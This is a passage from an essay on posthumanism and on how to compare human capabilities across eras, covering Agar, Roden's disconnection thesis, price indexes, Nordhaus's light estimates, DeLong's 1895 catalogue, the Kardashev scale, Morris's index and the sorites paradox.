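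If Buchanan is right, Bostrom's "current human being" is already the product of many enhancements, so it is hard to maintain that enhancement in itself makes anyone stop being human. Andersen (2012), in *Get Ready For Cognitive Enhancement*, goes further and suggests that making ourselves artificially smarter may be what made us human. But a long history of enhancement does not show that people could undergo any amount of it and still be human.

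### Agar's limit

According to McBain's (2014) review of *Truly Human Enhancement*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement, up to or slightly beyond what is now possible for human beings, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond it. He sees no moral difference in principle between genetic and environmental methods. Blackford (2021) notes in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar's benchmarks in an earlier book were Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's running and Jeanne Calment's 122-year life.

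Agar contrasts two ways of valuing an enhancement. On the objective ideal, a larger improvement is always worth more. On the anthropocentric ideal, which he defends, people judge improvements by human standards, and a smaller one can be worth more than a larger one. He grants that radical enhancement could bring great practical benefits, such as cures for diseases, but he worries about the goods internal to an activity, such as the satisfaction of learning to play chess well. He thinks these goods increase with ability up to a point and then decline.

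Agar argues that we value feats we can imagine performing, an idea he calls veridical engagement. John Danaher's blog post *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) describes two of Agar's examples. Haile Gebrselassie ran the 2008 Berlin marathon in 2:03:59, and ordinary runners can imagine something like his effort. If tiny robots in the blood let people sprint for fifteen minutes, they might need a 262-mile race to challenge them, and Agar expects us to find that less interesting. In chess, amateurs can follow Garry Kasparov's notes on his games, but nobody can think like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second.

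Danaher is not convinced by the marathon example. He can imagine sprinting and he can imagine running for a very long time, so he does not see why he cannot imagine both together. He also points out that Agar seems to be explaining what interests people, which does not establish what they ought to value. Danaher accepts the chess example, but later events have weakened it. DeepMind's AlphaZero program taught itself to play far better than any person. Grandmasters could not calculate as it did, but they could still appreciate its games. They studied them with great interest and copied some of its ideas, such as pushing the pawn in front of a rook far up the board.

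The most serious difficulty for Agar is that what is "now possible" changes over time, just as what is "current" does. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that computers have already extended human intellectual abilities far beyond what was possible at the end of the eighteenth century, and asks whether someone like Agar who had foreseen computers then would have been justified in condemning them. A forager could have objected to literacy on the same grounds, since someone who has never seen writing cannot imagine the pleasure of finishing a novel.

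Agar could reasonably reply that foragers' descendants learned to read and to enjoy reading with the same kind of mind as their ancestors, so literacy never took them beyond human standards. But this would replace his original limit with a test of whether human minds can learn to value an activity, regardless of what is possible today. The 1998 debate's dispute about comprehension would then arise again about value, and it would be just as hard to settle in advance.

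According to IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Agar treats respect for other persons as compulsory but valuing humanness as a voluntary, local choice. He also accepts that people who became superhuman might find their new abilities thrilling. Blackford concludes from this that radical enhancement would change the values by which people later judged it. Literacy has probably done this already. When literate people say that learning to read was worthwhile, they rely on tastes and ambitions that reading helped to form. People before and after a change can therefore disagree about whether it was an improvement without either side being mistaken.

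### Roden's Wide Human

In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted that technology might divide humanity into two or more species, one of them "groping unsteadily beyond" the human. He expected the new species to have greater powers. Roden keeps the idea of a division but does not require posthumans to have greater powers. He developed this account at length in *Posthuman Life* (2014).

He begins with what he calls the Wide Human, the network of people and the things they depend on and maintain, including languages, laws, cities, machines and domestic animals. An entity belongs as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes something to it. Toothbrushes and pet pigs both belong. People belong as well, because much of what they can do depends on the network. People learn to divide large numbers, for example, by using a routine that others worked out and wrote down.

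Roden then defines descent broadly enough to include machines. A wide descendant is anything that results from a technical process caused by part of the network or by an earlier wide descendant. Genetically altered children, uploaded minds and artificial intelligences would all qualify. A wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it has stopped belonging to the Wide Human because of technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of something that has.

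By this definition, no one has ever become posthuman. Roden denies that the shift from foraging to settled life was a disconnection, because it changed the network without enabling any part of it to function outside it. Foragers and city dwellers therefore both count as human, as they do under Agar's earlier proposal that posthumans would be people who could no longer have children with the rest of humanity. Roden rejects that proposal because biologists can move genes between species that do not interbreed, and because machines do not reproduce sexually.

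He has two main reasons for leaving powers out of his definition. One is that posthumans might lose some abilities while gaining others. He imagines people who share thoughts directly, in a rich, non-linguistic form, until they can no longer hold beliefs that a sentence could express. There is no obvious way to calculate whether their abilities would have increased or decreased overall. He also mentions the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective with great technical power whose members have lost the capacity to reflect and choose for themselves.

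His other reason is to avoid relying on a human essence, a property that every human must have. He compares the Wide Human to a species as many biologists understand it, an individual thing that has a history and whose parts can leave it. A new species only has to have branched off from the old one and need not lack some essential feature of it.

### Pigs and islanders

The original definition had the awkward result that a discarded mobile phone seems to have left the network, because it no longer contributes anything to it. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden 2018) explains that only agents can disconnect. The standard for agency is very low, since any system that maintains itself and can use its surroundings to survive counts as an agent.

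That rules out the phone, but some pigs could still qualify. Suppose that breeders give pigs a gene for surviving extreme cold, and some escape and start a wild herd where ordinary pigs would have died. By the letter of the definition, these pigs are posthuman, because the herd maintains itself, descends from part of the Wide Human, and lives outside it as a result of a technical alteration. Roden could exclude them by pointing out that he is concerned with "powerful nonhuman agents" (2018). But he would then need to say how powerful, which would bring back the scale of capabilities he hoped to do without.

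Defining the posthuman by separation would wrongly include some isolated human societies. The Moriori settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, around 1500 and had no contact with outsiders until a British ship arrived in 1791. Canoes had made it possible for them to live for almost three centuries without depending on the rest of humanity or contributing to it.

Roden has a good answer to this objection. He writes that a disconnection could happen when beings have properties that make their possible forms of association separate from ours. The Moriori lived apart from other people but were able to join them. Separation in this sense depends on what beings can do together, not on distance. Roden's test is therefore partly about capacities, but it needs only one, the capacity to take part in a shared society, and it does not require ranking beings by how much of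 any quality they have.

### Why nobody could describe posthumans beforehand

Roden holds that no one can know what posthumans would be like before they exist. He argues that very different technologies could produce a disconnection, so knowing that one had occurred would reveal almost nothing about the beings involved. We also cannot tell which of those technologies are feasible. He thinks the only sure proof that a technology can work is a working model, and once someone has built a model that could lead to a disconnection, the process may already be starting. He concludes that disconnections are probably "diachronically emergent", meaning that people could find out the result only by letting the process run.

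He expects that after one disconnection people could predict others of the same type, and he thinks "Posthuman Studies" might become an ordinary field of research. He is more optimistic than Vinge about whether people could understand posthumans.

The claim about feasibility is too strong. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago took measurements on small piles of uranium and graphite, calculated how large a pile would have to be to sustain a chain reaction, and then built one that worked at close to that size. Partial models and good theory can justify confidence before the real thing exists. Roden also makes a conditional prediction. He imagines a being that can alter its own structure as finely as it likes. He argues that if nobody can infer mental states from physical facts, this being would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire, because it could never work out what its next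 alteration would make it believe. If that argument is good, it tells us something about a possible posthuman before one exists.

A weaker version of his claim is more plausible: we can learn almost nothing about posthumans from the definition alone, except that they could manage without us. This is enough to raise his practical problem. He thinks people have a duty to assess what their technology may produce, but cannot assess posthumans until some exist. He infers that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them.

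He considers the objection that caution should come first. He replies that a very strict rule of caution would forbid almost every decision about technology, including giving one up. A moderate rule would require some evidence of harm, but on his account that evidence will not appear until a disconnection is close. His reply shows that precaution would be difficult, but not that going ahead would be wise, since people may have good reason to avoid a risk they cannot assess without taking it.

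### What separation gains and costs

The two accounts give opposite answers in several cases:

| Case | Posthuman by Bostrom's test | Posthuman by Roden's test |
|---|---|---|
| People who stay healthy for 500 years but still need farms, hospitals and one another | Yes | No |
| An AI that beats everyone at every cognitive task, in data centres that people build and power | Yes | No |
| Self-copying machines, no cleverer than a rat, that find their own materials and energy and wear out after ten years | No | Yes |

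The main advantage of Roden's test is that it does not have to specify how much memory or how many years of health would be enough to count as posthuman. It also gives the same answer whoever applies it. A forager and an astronaut could agree that a colony of machines was surviving without human help, even if only one of them understood how. The test is therefore closer to an absolute criterion than Bostrom's, although independence comes in degrees.

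The drawback of Roden's separation criterion is that a civilisation can become arbitrarily powerful without crossing the threshold, provided that its parts continue to depend on one another. If everyone lived for 500 years and thought a thousand times faster, the Wide Human would have changed enormously, but nothing would have left it. Biologists have a similar difficulty with species. They can say when one population has split from another, but when a single population changes slowly for a million years without splitting, they have to decide for themselves where to put the boundary. Roden's criterion doesn't support the claim that industrial society transcended the world of the foragers, however large the difference in power.

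Dependence can also end gradually. Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures* reads the disconnection thesis largely as an attempt to find a clear boundary in a confusing continuum. If so, the attempt only partly succeeded, because Roden accepts that a disconnection may happen gradually and remain incomplete. In 2013 he judged that AI was still inside the network because people had to build, maintain and power it. That is still true of AI systems in late 2026, even though they can do far more.

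By 2018 Roden had come to doubt that his thesis could identify a disconnection. He argued that some posthumans might not be recognisable as agents, and admitted that the thesis has "no criteria for determining when disconnection occurs". The 2013 version is easier to apply, at least to machines. Machines would have left the Wide Human if they kept working and making more of themselves after people stopped supplying them with power and spare parts.

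## Comparing capabilities between eras

Roden left powers out of his definition partly because he saw no obvious way to add up gains and losses. Anyone who claims that we exceed our ancestors' capabilities has to add them up or find a comparison that doesn't require it. Comparing is easy when only one ability changes, such as how far people can throw a spear. But thousands of abilities changed between the forager's camp and the city, some for the worse.

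### Everything they could do, and more

The simplest comparison uses set inclusion. If C(A) is the set of things society A can reliably do, then society B exceeds society A when C(B) contains everything in C(A) and at least one more thing. The test requires no prices or weights, and anyone working from the same two lists would get the same answer.

Anders Sandberg gave an informal version in his comment for the 1998 debate. He wrote that a Greek engineer could do what Egyptian engineers had done centuries earlier "plus some extra tricks", and that a modern engineer can do what the Greek could and more. He acknowledged that some techniques, such as building pyramids and making Roman concrete, had vanished when civilisations collapsed. But he thought that people generally pass on knowledge for as long as it is useful, and that even lost knowledge may survive unused in ruins and manuscripts.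 He treated whether a modern engineer could afford to do what the Egyptians did as a separate question.

Whether a society has a capability depends partly on how long it is given to demonstrate it. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969. By 1980 it still had engineers and drawings, but the production lines for the rockets had closed, and another landing would have taken years to prepare. If the limit is a month, the United States had lost the ability by 1980. A limit of twenty years would mean that it still had the ability then, but also that it already had it in 1961, before it had put anyone into orbit.

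### What the Tasmanians stopped making

The most famous case of technological loss is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) reports in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians Europeans met in the eighteenth century had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and various nets.

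The Tasmanians' ancestors had made some things that later Tasmanians did not. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich thinks fitted winter clothing probably disappeared too, because people seem to have used some of the bone tools to make it. Fish bones also disappear, though one archaeologist suspects the fish had come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Over the same period, the Tasmanians slightly improved their stone tools.

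Henrich explains this mixture with a model of imperfect copying. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. The most common result falls short by an amount α, but luck and experiment spread the results by an amount β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where N is the number of people who learn from one another and ε is a constant, about 0.577. Skill grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − ε). A fairly easy skill, with α five times β, needs about 83 learners. A harder one, with α eight times β, needs about 1,670. If the sea cut a pool of 5,000 learners to 1,000, people would go on getting better at the first skill while they gradually lost the second.

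In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues deny that Tasmania fits the model. They say bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which take more skill. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies learn mainly from the best performer, because field studies more often find children learning from their parents.

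In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answer the second criticism better than the first. If people copy the best performer only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p, so skills change more slowly but in the same direction. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that the theory depended little on it. Experiments have not settled whether larger groups accumulate more skill. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which they did, but in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people folding paper planes improved on earlier designs when they had one predecessor to learn from, but not when they had two or four.

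Under set inclusion, losing a single capability for any reason prevents a later era from ranking above an earlier one. Both sides accept that the Tasmanians stopped making bone points. If they also improved their stone tools, the earlier and later Tasmanians could each do something the other could not, so the test does not rank them. It may not even rank the mainlanders above the Tasmanians. The mainlanders had *almost* the entire Tasmanian toolkit, but if they lacked even one of its 24 items, their hundreds of extra tools would not be enough to rank them higher.

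The problem gets worse as the list of skills grows. Suppose a society has 1,000 skills, each with a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving the next few centuries, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them survive is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The society will almost certainly lose at least one skill, and so fail to exceed its own past, however much it invents in the meantime. Some skills do last. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* found no evidence that our ancestors forgot how to make stone tools between 3.3 and 1.5 million years ago. But stone tools were useful to everyone throughout that time, which is true of few other skills.

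The comparison also depends on whether we list what a society can do or what a person can do. Foragers could light a fire without matches, follow an animal's tracks and recognise dozens of edible plants. Most city dwellers can do none of this, but they can read and drive, so neither person exceeds the other. The city as a whole can still produce good flint blades, because a few residents, mostly archaeologists, know how to make them. Vaesen and colleagues note that in a society of specialists nobody has to master everything, which leaves people free to learn harder tasks, such as blacksmithing. Division of labour can therefore increase the number of things a society can do while reducing the number any one member could do alone.

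Describing capabilities by their purpose makes some comparisons between eras possible. Hardly anyone now makes tallow candles, but anyone with a switch can light a room, so if the capability is described as lighting a room, it hasn't been lost. A description this broad can hide large differences, though, because a forager with a fire could light a room too. It is then more useful to compare how much light each could have and how much money or effort it took.

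### Two sets of prices

Once amounts matter, comparing eras means weighing gains in one thing against losses or smaller gains in another, and economists usually use prices as the weights. The invented example below has only two goods and measures prices in hours of labour, which avoids comparing the money of different eras.

| | Earlier era | Later era |
|---|---|---|
| Food consumed | 10 units | 20 units |
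| Light consumed | 1 unit | 1,000 units |
| Price of food | 1 hour | 0.5 hours |
| Price of light | 10 hours | 0.001 hours |

To find how much consumption grew, value both eras' consumption at the same prices and divide. At the earlier prices the result is

(20 × 1 + 1,000 × 10) / (10 × 1 + 1 × 10) = 10,020 / 20 = 501

and at the later prices it is

(20 × 0.5 + 1,000 × 0.001) / (10 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.001) = 11 / 5.001 ≈ 2.2

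The first figure is a Laspeyres index and the second a Paasche index, named after two German economists of the 1870s. Both are correct. People in the earlier era spent half of their 20 hours on light, so the thousandfold increase in light gets half the weight in the first figure. By the later era, light has become so plentiful that people spend only one of their 11 hours on it, so the increase barely affects the second figure.

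The Laspeyres index measures, from the ancestors' viewpoint, how many hours an ancestor would have had to work to live as the descendants do, which is 10,020 instead of 20. The Paasche index measures how many hours a descendant would have to work to live as the ancestors did, which is about five out of eleven.

The figure of 501 exaggerates what the change would have been worth to an ancestor, who would have preferred more food long before buying the thousandth unit of light. If the quantities are for one week, the ancestor would also need 10,020 hours of work in a week that has 168. The figure of 2.2 is too low because it values even the first unit of light, for which ancestors gave up ten hours, at the price of the thousandth. Statisticians often compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two, which here is about 33. This works well from one year to the next, when the indexes nearly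 agree, but in this case 33 is not the answer to either person's question.

So a test such as "a hundred times what our ancestors could do" is clearly met at one set of prices and clearly not met at the other, even though nobody disputes the facts. The earlier finding that steady growth keeps the ratio between generations constant depends on there being a single growth rate, but there are at least two when the mix of goods changes this much.

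### The price of light

The real price of light has fallen further than the invented one. William Nordhaus, an economist who later devised tests for an approaching economic singularity, wanted to track a service that people had needed in every era and that had not itself changed. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), he chose light and estimated its price back to Babylonian times.

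Some of the evidence came from his own experiments, which the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes. Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood and recorded the firelight with a Minolta light meter. The fire lasted three hours. Then he filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil, and an eggcupful burned all day with a brighter, steadier light. Combining measurements like these with wages and prices, he could work out how much light people got for 60 hours of labour:

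| Source of light | Continuous light for 60 hours of labour |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | The equivalent of 54 minutes from a modern bulb |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten bulb, 1920 | More than 5 months |
| Electric light, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

From the first row to the last, the cost falls by a factor of about 500,000.

Conventional price statistics missed most of the fall in the cost of light because statisticians recorded price changes within each technology but not the drop when people moved to the next one. They followed the price of one product, such as candles, and later switched to another, such as lamp oil or electricity. Nordhaus calculated that a traditional index overstated the growth in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

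A single service can change far more than average output per head. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, output per head in the United Kingdom was 15 times higher in 2000 than in 1800. Over the same period, the cost of lighting fell to less than one three-thousandth of its earlier level, and lighting use per person rose to 6,500 times as much.

Light is an extreme case, however, and Nordhaus concluded only that the growth of wages and output in general "may have been significantly understated". He also chose light because it is easy to measure. A light meter works equally well on a campfire and a light bulb, but there is no such instrument for conversation or the quality of a meal.

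### A shopping catalogue from 1895

Brad DeLong compared many goods instead of one. DeLong (1997), in *Slouching Towards Utopia?*, took prices from the 1895 catalogue of Montgomery Ward, then the largest mail-order business in the United States. For each item he worked out how long an average American worker needed to produce enough to pay for it, in 1895 and in 1997. These are some of his results:

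| Item | Hours in 1895 | Hours in 1997 | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-speed bicycle | 260 | 7.2 | 36.1 |
| 100-piece dinner set | 44 | 3.6 | 12.2 |
| Hair brush | 16 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | 140 | 33.8 | 4.1 |
| Steinway piano | 2,400 | 1,107.6 | 2.2 |
| Sterling silver teaspoon | 26 | 34.0 | 0.8 |

DeLong found that Americans had become 36 times richer in a century if measured in bicycles, but slightly poorer if measured in silver teaspoons. Someone who cared only about having a butler would find no change, since an hour of a butler's time cost about an hour of an average worker's time at the start and end of the century. DeLong got roughly an eightfold increase when he averaged over all the goods that people made in both periods.

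Whether a teaspoon has become cheaper depends on how we describe what it provides. The economist David Henderson, writing at Econlib (2015), was suspicious of the 34-hour figure, and one of his readers found silver teaspoons on eBay for between $5 and $25. But Henderson also quoted the explanation that DeLong (2000) gave in *Cornucopia*, a later version of the study. A teaspoon has become more expensive if it has to be silver, but it costs a fiftieth of what it did if it only has to be rustproof.

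The piano shows the same ambiguity on a larger scale. In 1895 a household that wanted music on demand needed an instrument and someone who could play it. By 1997 it needed a portable stereo and a CD, which together cost about 10 hours' wages. Measured in hours of work, the price of a piano had fallen by about half, while the price of hearing piano music at home had fallen by a factor of 240. DeLong grants that live and recorded music are different experiences, but asks whether you would rather hear a recording of one of the world's best pianists or your cousin Sarah playing live.

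According to national statistics, American output per worker was about $12,000 in 1890 and $57,000 a century later, both in 1996 prices. DeLong explains that the earlier figure is based on what everything Americans produced in 1890 would sell for if a time machine brought it to 1996. This is the Paasche viewpoint, which values goods at the later era's prices. It gives nearly a fivefold increase, or about sevenfold after allowing for shorter working hours. But it doesn't account for the wider choice of goods in 1996, when a person with $12,000 could spend part of it on antibiotics or a telephone call, while a person in 1890 could buy only what already existed.

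Prices from the earlier era do not solve this problem. The ancestor in the invented example could buy light for ten hours of work a unit, but a good that no amount of work could buy has no earlier price, and a Laspeyres index that includes it has no finite value. *How Fast Is Modern Economic Growth?* (DeLong, 1998) describes Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the early nineteenth century, who died of an abscess. Ten dollars' worth of antibiotics and fifteen minutes of a nurse's time could have cured him. DeLong concludes that modern growth is "off the scale" when measured by how many times the average income of the past someone then would have needed to live as well as an average American in 1998.

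DeLong supports this with Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, a best-selling novel of the late 1880s. Its hero wakes in the year 2000 and learns that people can listen to any of four orchestras by telephone. He says that if people in his own century had managed this, they would have considered "the limit of human felicity already attained". Bellamy was trying to imagine a utopia. DeLong thinks that a record shop in 1998 would have stopped Bellamy's heart, though people at the time hardly thought about their CD collections.

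DeLong also imagined his family being sent back to 1890 with twelve times the average output per worker to live on. They would have a fifteen-room house and at least three servants, but he is sure they would be unhappy. This is partly a matter of taste, and he admits that other people's guesses are as good as his. A rich woman of 1890 might have been just as miserable in his house in 1997, with nobody to cook or answer the door. But his first reason, that he would have died of pneumonia as a child without antibiotics and adrenaline, is harder to attribute to taste.

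Estimates that try to include new goods vary widely. DeLong reports that Nordhaus estimated that real wages grew between 21-fold and 182-fold over a century. In 1998 DeLong used an official commission's finding that statistics understated productivity growth by about one percentage point a year. He calculated that American productivity had doubled five times since the Civil War instead of three, which makes it 32 times higher instead of eight. He warned that these gains went only to those who could afford the new goods. Poor people who still spend nearly everything on food, clothing and rent gain much less from the invention of the notebook computer.

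### One number for a civilisation

Some scales avoid prices by measuring a single physical quantity. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted possible civilisations into three types by their use of energy, with the later types using the output of a star and of a galaxy. Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Type I comes at 10¹⁶ watts, Type II at 10²⁶ and Type III at 10³⁶, so each tenth of a point means ten times as much power.

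If five million foragers used 200 watts each, mostly as food and firewood, they used 10⁹ watts in total, which gives a Kardashev rating (K) of 0.3. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives 0.73. Total power use has therefore risen 20,000-fold, but the population has grown roughly 1,600-fold, so each person uses only about 12 times as much. A world of 100 billion foragers, each using 200 watts, would also have a K of 0.73.

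The Kardashev scale is an absolute criterion, since watts do not depend on who is judging, but it measures how much power a civilisation uses, not what it achieves with it. When a household replaces a 60-watt bulb with an equally bright 8-watt one, it can do everything it did before, but its contribution to K falls. Most of the 500,000-fold fall in the price of light came from producing more light per unit of fuel and earning more per hour of work, and the scale does not measure these gains in efficiency.

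The historian Ian Morris measured social development, by which he meant a society's ability to get things done, with an index of four traits: energy captured per person, the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology. Muehlhauser took his figures for energy and war from this work. For each trait, Morris gave 250 points to whichever region, East or West, led in the year 2000, and scored everything else in proportion. The West scored about 906 points for 2000 and about 43 for the height of the Roman Empire. Of those 43 points, about 34 came from energy, about nine from the size of Rome, and less than one from war-making capacity and information technology combined.

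Critics object to the choice of traits, to the guesswork in the early scores for war and information, and to giving all four traits equal weight. Some also dislike ranking societies at all, because Europeans have often used such rankings to justify ruling other people. Morris answered many of these objections in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013). He argued that moderate changes to the scores would not alter the general shape of his curves, which show very slow growth for thousands of years and a leap after 1800.

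That seems right about the shape, but the size of the leap depends on the weights, as it did with food and light. On Morris's index, the West of 2000 scores 21 times as high as Rome. Energy per person had grown only about sevenfold and the largest city about seventeenfold, while the other two traits together had grown from less than one point to 500. Morris weighted the four traits equally in 2000, which in effect let the later era set the weights. If he had weighted them equally in Roman times instead, the same data would show a more than 250-fold increase. Two people could therefore agree on every estimate in the index and still differ by a factor of more than ten about how far one era exceeded the other.

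### More capable and no better off

Morris did not mean that a society with more points was a better one. Philippe Verdoux thinks many enthusiasts for technology make that mistake. His *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009) quotes Bostrom's concession that it is "far from a conceptual truth" that greater technological capability makes things go better, and argues that the historical evidence is worse than Bostrom supposed.

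Part of his argument is that people count the problems technology has solved but forget to ask where those problems came from. His example is "grey goo", imaginary microscopic machines that consume everything to copy themselves. Kurzweil suggested building other microscopic machines to stop them. If both kinds existed and the second kind worked, people would be about as safe as they are now, at considerable expense. By set inclusion, however, they would have gained two capabilities, making the goo and stopping it.

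He also draws on the anthropologist Mark Cohen, who found that health declined after people took up farming. Cohen thought that European city dwellers of the fourteenth to eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst nourished, most diseased and shortest-lived people in history. Writers who compare the present with that period see a great improvement and wrongly extend the trend back to the Stone Age. A farming society could feed more people, build in stone and keep written records, so it would score higher than a band of foragers on Morris's index and the Kardashev scale, even if most of its members were hungrier and sicker.

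Verdoux's account of recent times is too gloomy. Following Cohen, who was writing in 1989, he says that improvements in health went largely to affluent people in the industrialised West. But Muehlhauser charted a rise in average life expectancy for the whole world. For some ten thousand years between the first farms and modern medicine, however, people's capabilities grew while their health, on Cohen's evidence, did not improve. During that time, greater capability was a very poor guide to how well most people lived.

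Verdoux also argues from existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom had listed 23 categories of them, most involving technology. Verdoux counts only one or two before 1945 and concludes that the number has risen at least twelvefold. This statistic is weak because anyone can change the total by splitting or merging categories, and four of the 23 are just labelled "something unforeseen". The underlying point is stronger, because our ancestors lacked the power to end human history, and any test that counts capabilities regardless of their purpose has to count that power as a gain.

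Verdoux supports developing enhancements because he considers it the least dangerous course available, though he denies that the history that led to them was progress. He thinks that banning dangerous technologies would drive research underground, and that abandoning technology altogether would cause immense suffering, because foraging could never feed the present population.

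## Differences of degree and differences of kind

Whatever weights people use to compare two eras, the result is an amount, such as twice or five hundred times. Two people could agree on the amount and still disagree about whether the later era is a different kind of condition or just much more of the same. This is hard to settle because nearly all the change came in small steps. If no single step took a society across a threshold, it is not obvious how the steps together could have.

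### One more invention

An argument that tradition credits to Eubulides of Miletus, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, implies that they could not. Philosophers call it the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version asked how many grains make one. For technology it runs like this:

1. The foragers of 12,000 years ago had not crossed the threshold.
2. If a society has not crossed the threshold, one more invention will not take it across.
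3. So no society ever crosses it, however many inventions people make.

The steam engine, which someone might cite as a decisive invention to reject the second premise, was itself a long series of improvements. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 could do little except pump water out of mines, and it burned a lot of coal. James Watt reduced its fuel use, and other engineers later made engines small enough to pull a train. None of these changes seems enough by itself to make a difference of kind, and most of the 12 million patents the United States has granted cover far smaller changes.

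However, the same reasoning works backwards. If a present-day city has crossed the threshold, and losing one invention never takes a society back across it, then removing inventions one at a time leads to the conclusion that the foragers had crossed it too. The two conclusions cannot both be true, so something must be wrong with the second premise, though philosophers disagree about what.

Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of the view that the boundary is sharp but nobody can find it. On this view, some particular invention took society across. We cannot know which, because the boundary depends on how everyone uses a word like "industrial", and slightly different usage would have moved it without anyone noticing. The question of whether society has crossed the threshold therefore always has a correct answer, even when no evidence could settle it, and failing to identify the moment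 of crossing does not show that there wasn't one. Critics find it hard to believe that such loose usage could pick out one invention from millions.

Supervaluationists hold that a vague word has many acceptable boundaries. A claim is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose that "England is an industrial society" could reasonably mean either that coal supplies at least half of the country's energy or that at least half of its people live in towns. Coal's share reached half around 1700, and the share of people living in towns reached half by the census of 1851. The claim is then false for 1600, true for 1900 and neither for 1800. "There was a year in which England became industrial" is true, because each definition supplies a year, although no year is the correct one. The second premise of the sorites is likewise false on every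 definition, but the invention that makes it false differs from one definition to the next. The theory's weakness is that the line between acceptable and unacceptable definitions is also vague.

Other philosophers treat truth as a matter of degree. Suppose that "this society has not crossed the threshold" falls evenly from completely true (1) to completely false (0) over a million inventions. Each invention lowers its truth by a millionth, so the premise that one more invention makes no difference is 0.999999 true every time. Relying on that premise once introduces almost no error, but relying on it a million times leads from a truth to a falsehood. The answer to whether society has crossed the threshold is then a number, perhaps 0.6, and there is no point in arguing about the date. But inventions do not all matter equally, so someone has to weight them, which is as difficult as comparing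 the importance of food and light.

### Blurred boundaries and arbitrary ones

All these theories allow for clear cases on both sides, so the lack of a sharp boundary does not show that there is no boundary. Nobody can say which grain of sand on a beach is the last of the land, but land and sea are still different. On a long, even hillside, people can agree to call everything over 500 metres "high". That boundary is much more exact than the one on the beach, but people have chosen it, and the ground at 510 metres is just like the ground at 490.

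We can tell the two cases apart by checking whether anything else changes with height. At the beach, the surface, plants and animals all change within a short distance, while at 500 metres on the hillside only the height changes. A threshold between eras also needs to coincide with changes in something besides the amount of capability. Otherwise, it is as arbitrary as the line at 500 metres.

Freezing is the standard example of steady change that produces something new. Water is liquid at both 5 °C and 1 °C. If it cools by a few more degrees, its molecules normally lock into a regular lattice, a change physicists call a phase transition. A lake can take weeks to go through this transition, and in the meantime it is partly ice and partly water.

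An abrupt change is not enough to prove a difference of kind, because there may also be a gradual route between the same two states. At ordinary pressure, water turns to steam abruptly at 100 °C. But above about 218 times atmospheric pressure, liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. Raising the pressure past that point, heating the water beyond 374 °C and then lowering the pressure turns it into steam without boiling it. The molecules of liquid water and steam are both disordered, and the two differ mainly in density. No gradual route is known between water and ice, since an arrangement of molecules either repeats regularly or does not.

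For a civilisation to go through something like freezing, there would have to be a quantity that changes steadily, as temperature does, and a structure that is absent before some point and present after it. Someone would also have to explain why the first produces the second. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi found a case around 1960 that fits human societies better than water does. Imagine a very large number of villages, with trade routes added between them at random. If each village has c routes on average, the share S of villages that belong to the largest connected network satisfies

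S = 1 − e^(−cS)

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is zero, so the largest network contains a negligible share of the villages. It contains about 18 per cent of them when c is 1.1, about 58 per cent at 1.5, and about 80 per cent at 2. People add one route at a time and no route is special, yet a network spanning the whole region appears soon after c passes 1. The change is more gradual with only a few hundred villages, and real traders do not choose their partners at random. But the example shows that many small steps can produce a new structure even if no single step does.

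### Hanson's growth modes

Economic growth is one place to look for such a change in human history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) derived hunting, farming and industrial growth modes by fitting curves to 54 estimates of world output. Most of the estimates came from Brad DeLong, who had calculated them from population estimates by assuming that income per head stayed close to subsistence for most of history.

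Hanson first added four exponential curves together. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable era and seemed to be there only to make the change to industry gradual enough. He then replaced the sum with a formula in which each transition has its own speed:

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is what the old mode would produce alone, y is what the new one would, and a sets the speed. If a is 1 the two simply add up. A larger value makes the switch faster, and a value near zero makes it very slow. If the old mode grows at rate r₁ and the new one at r₂, the growth rate of the whole economy is

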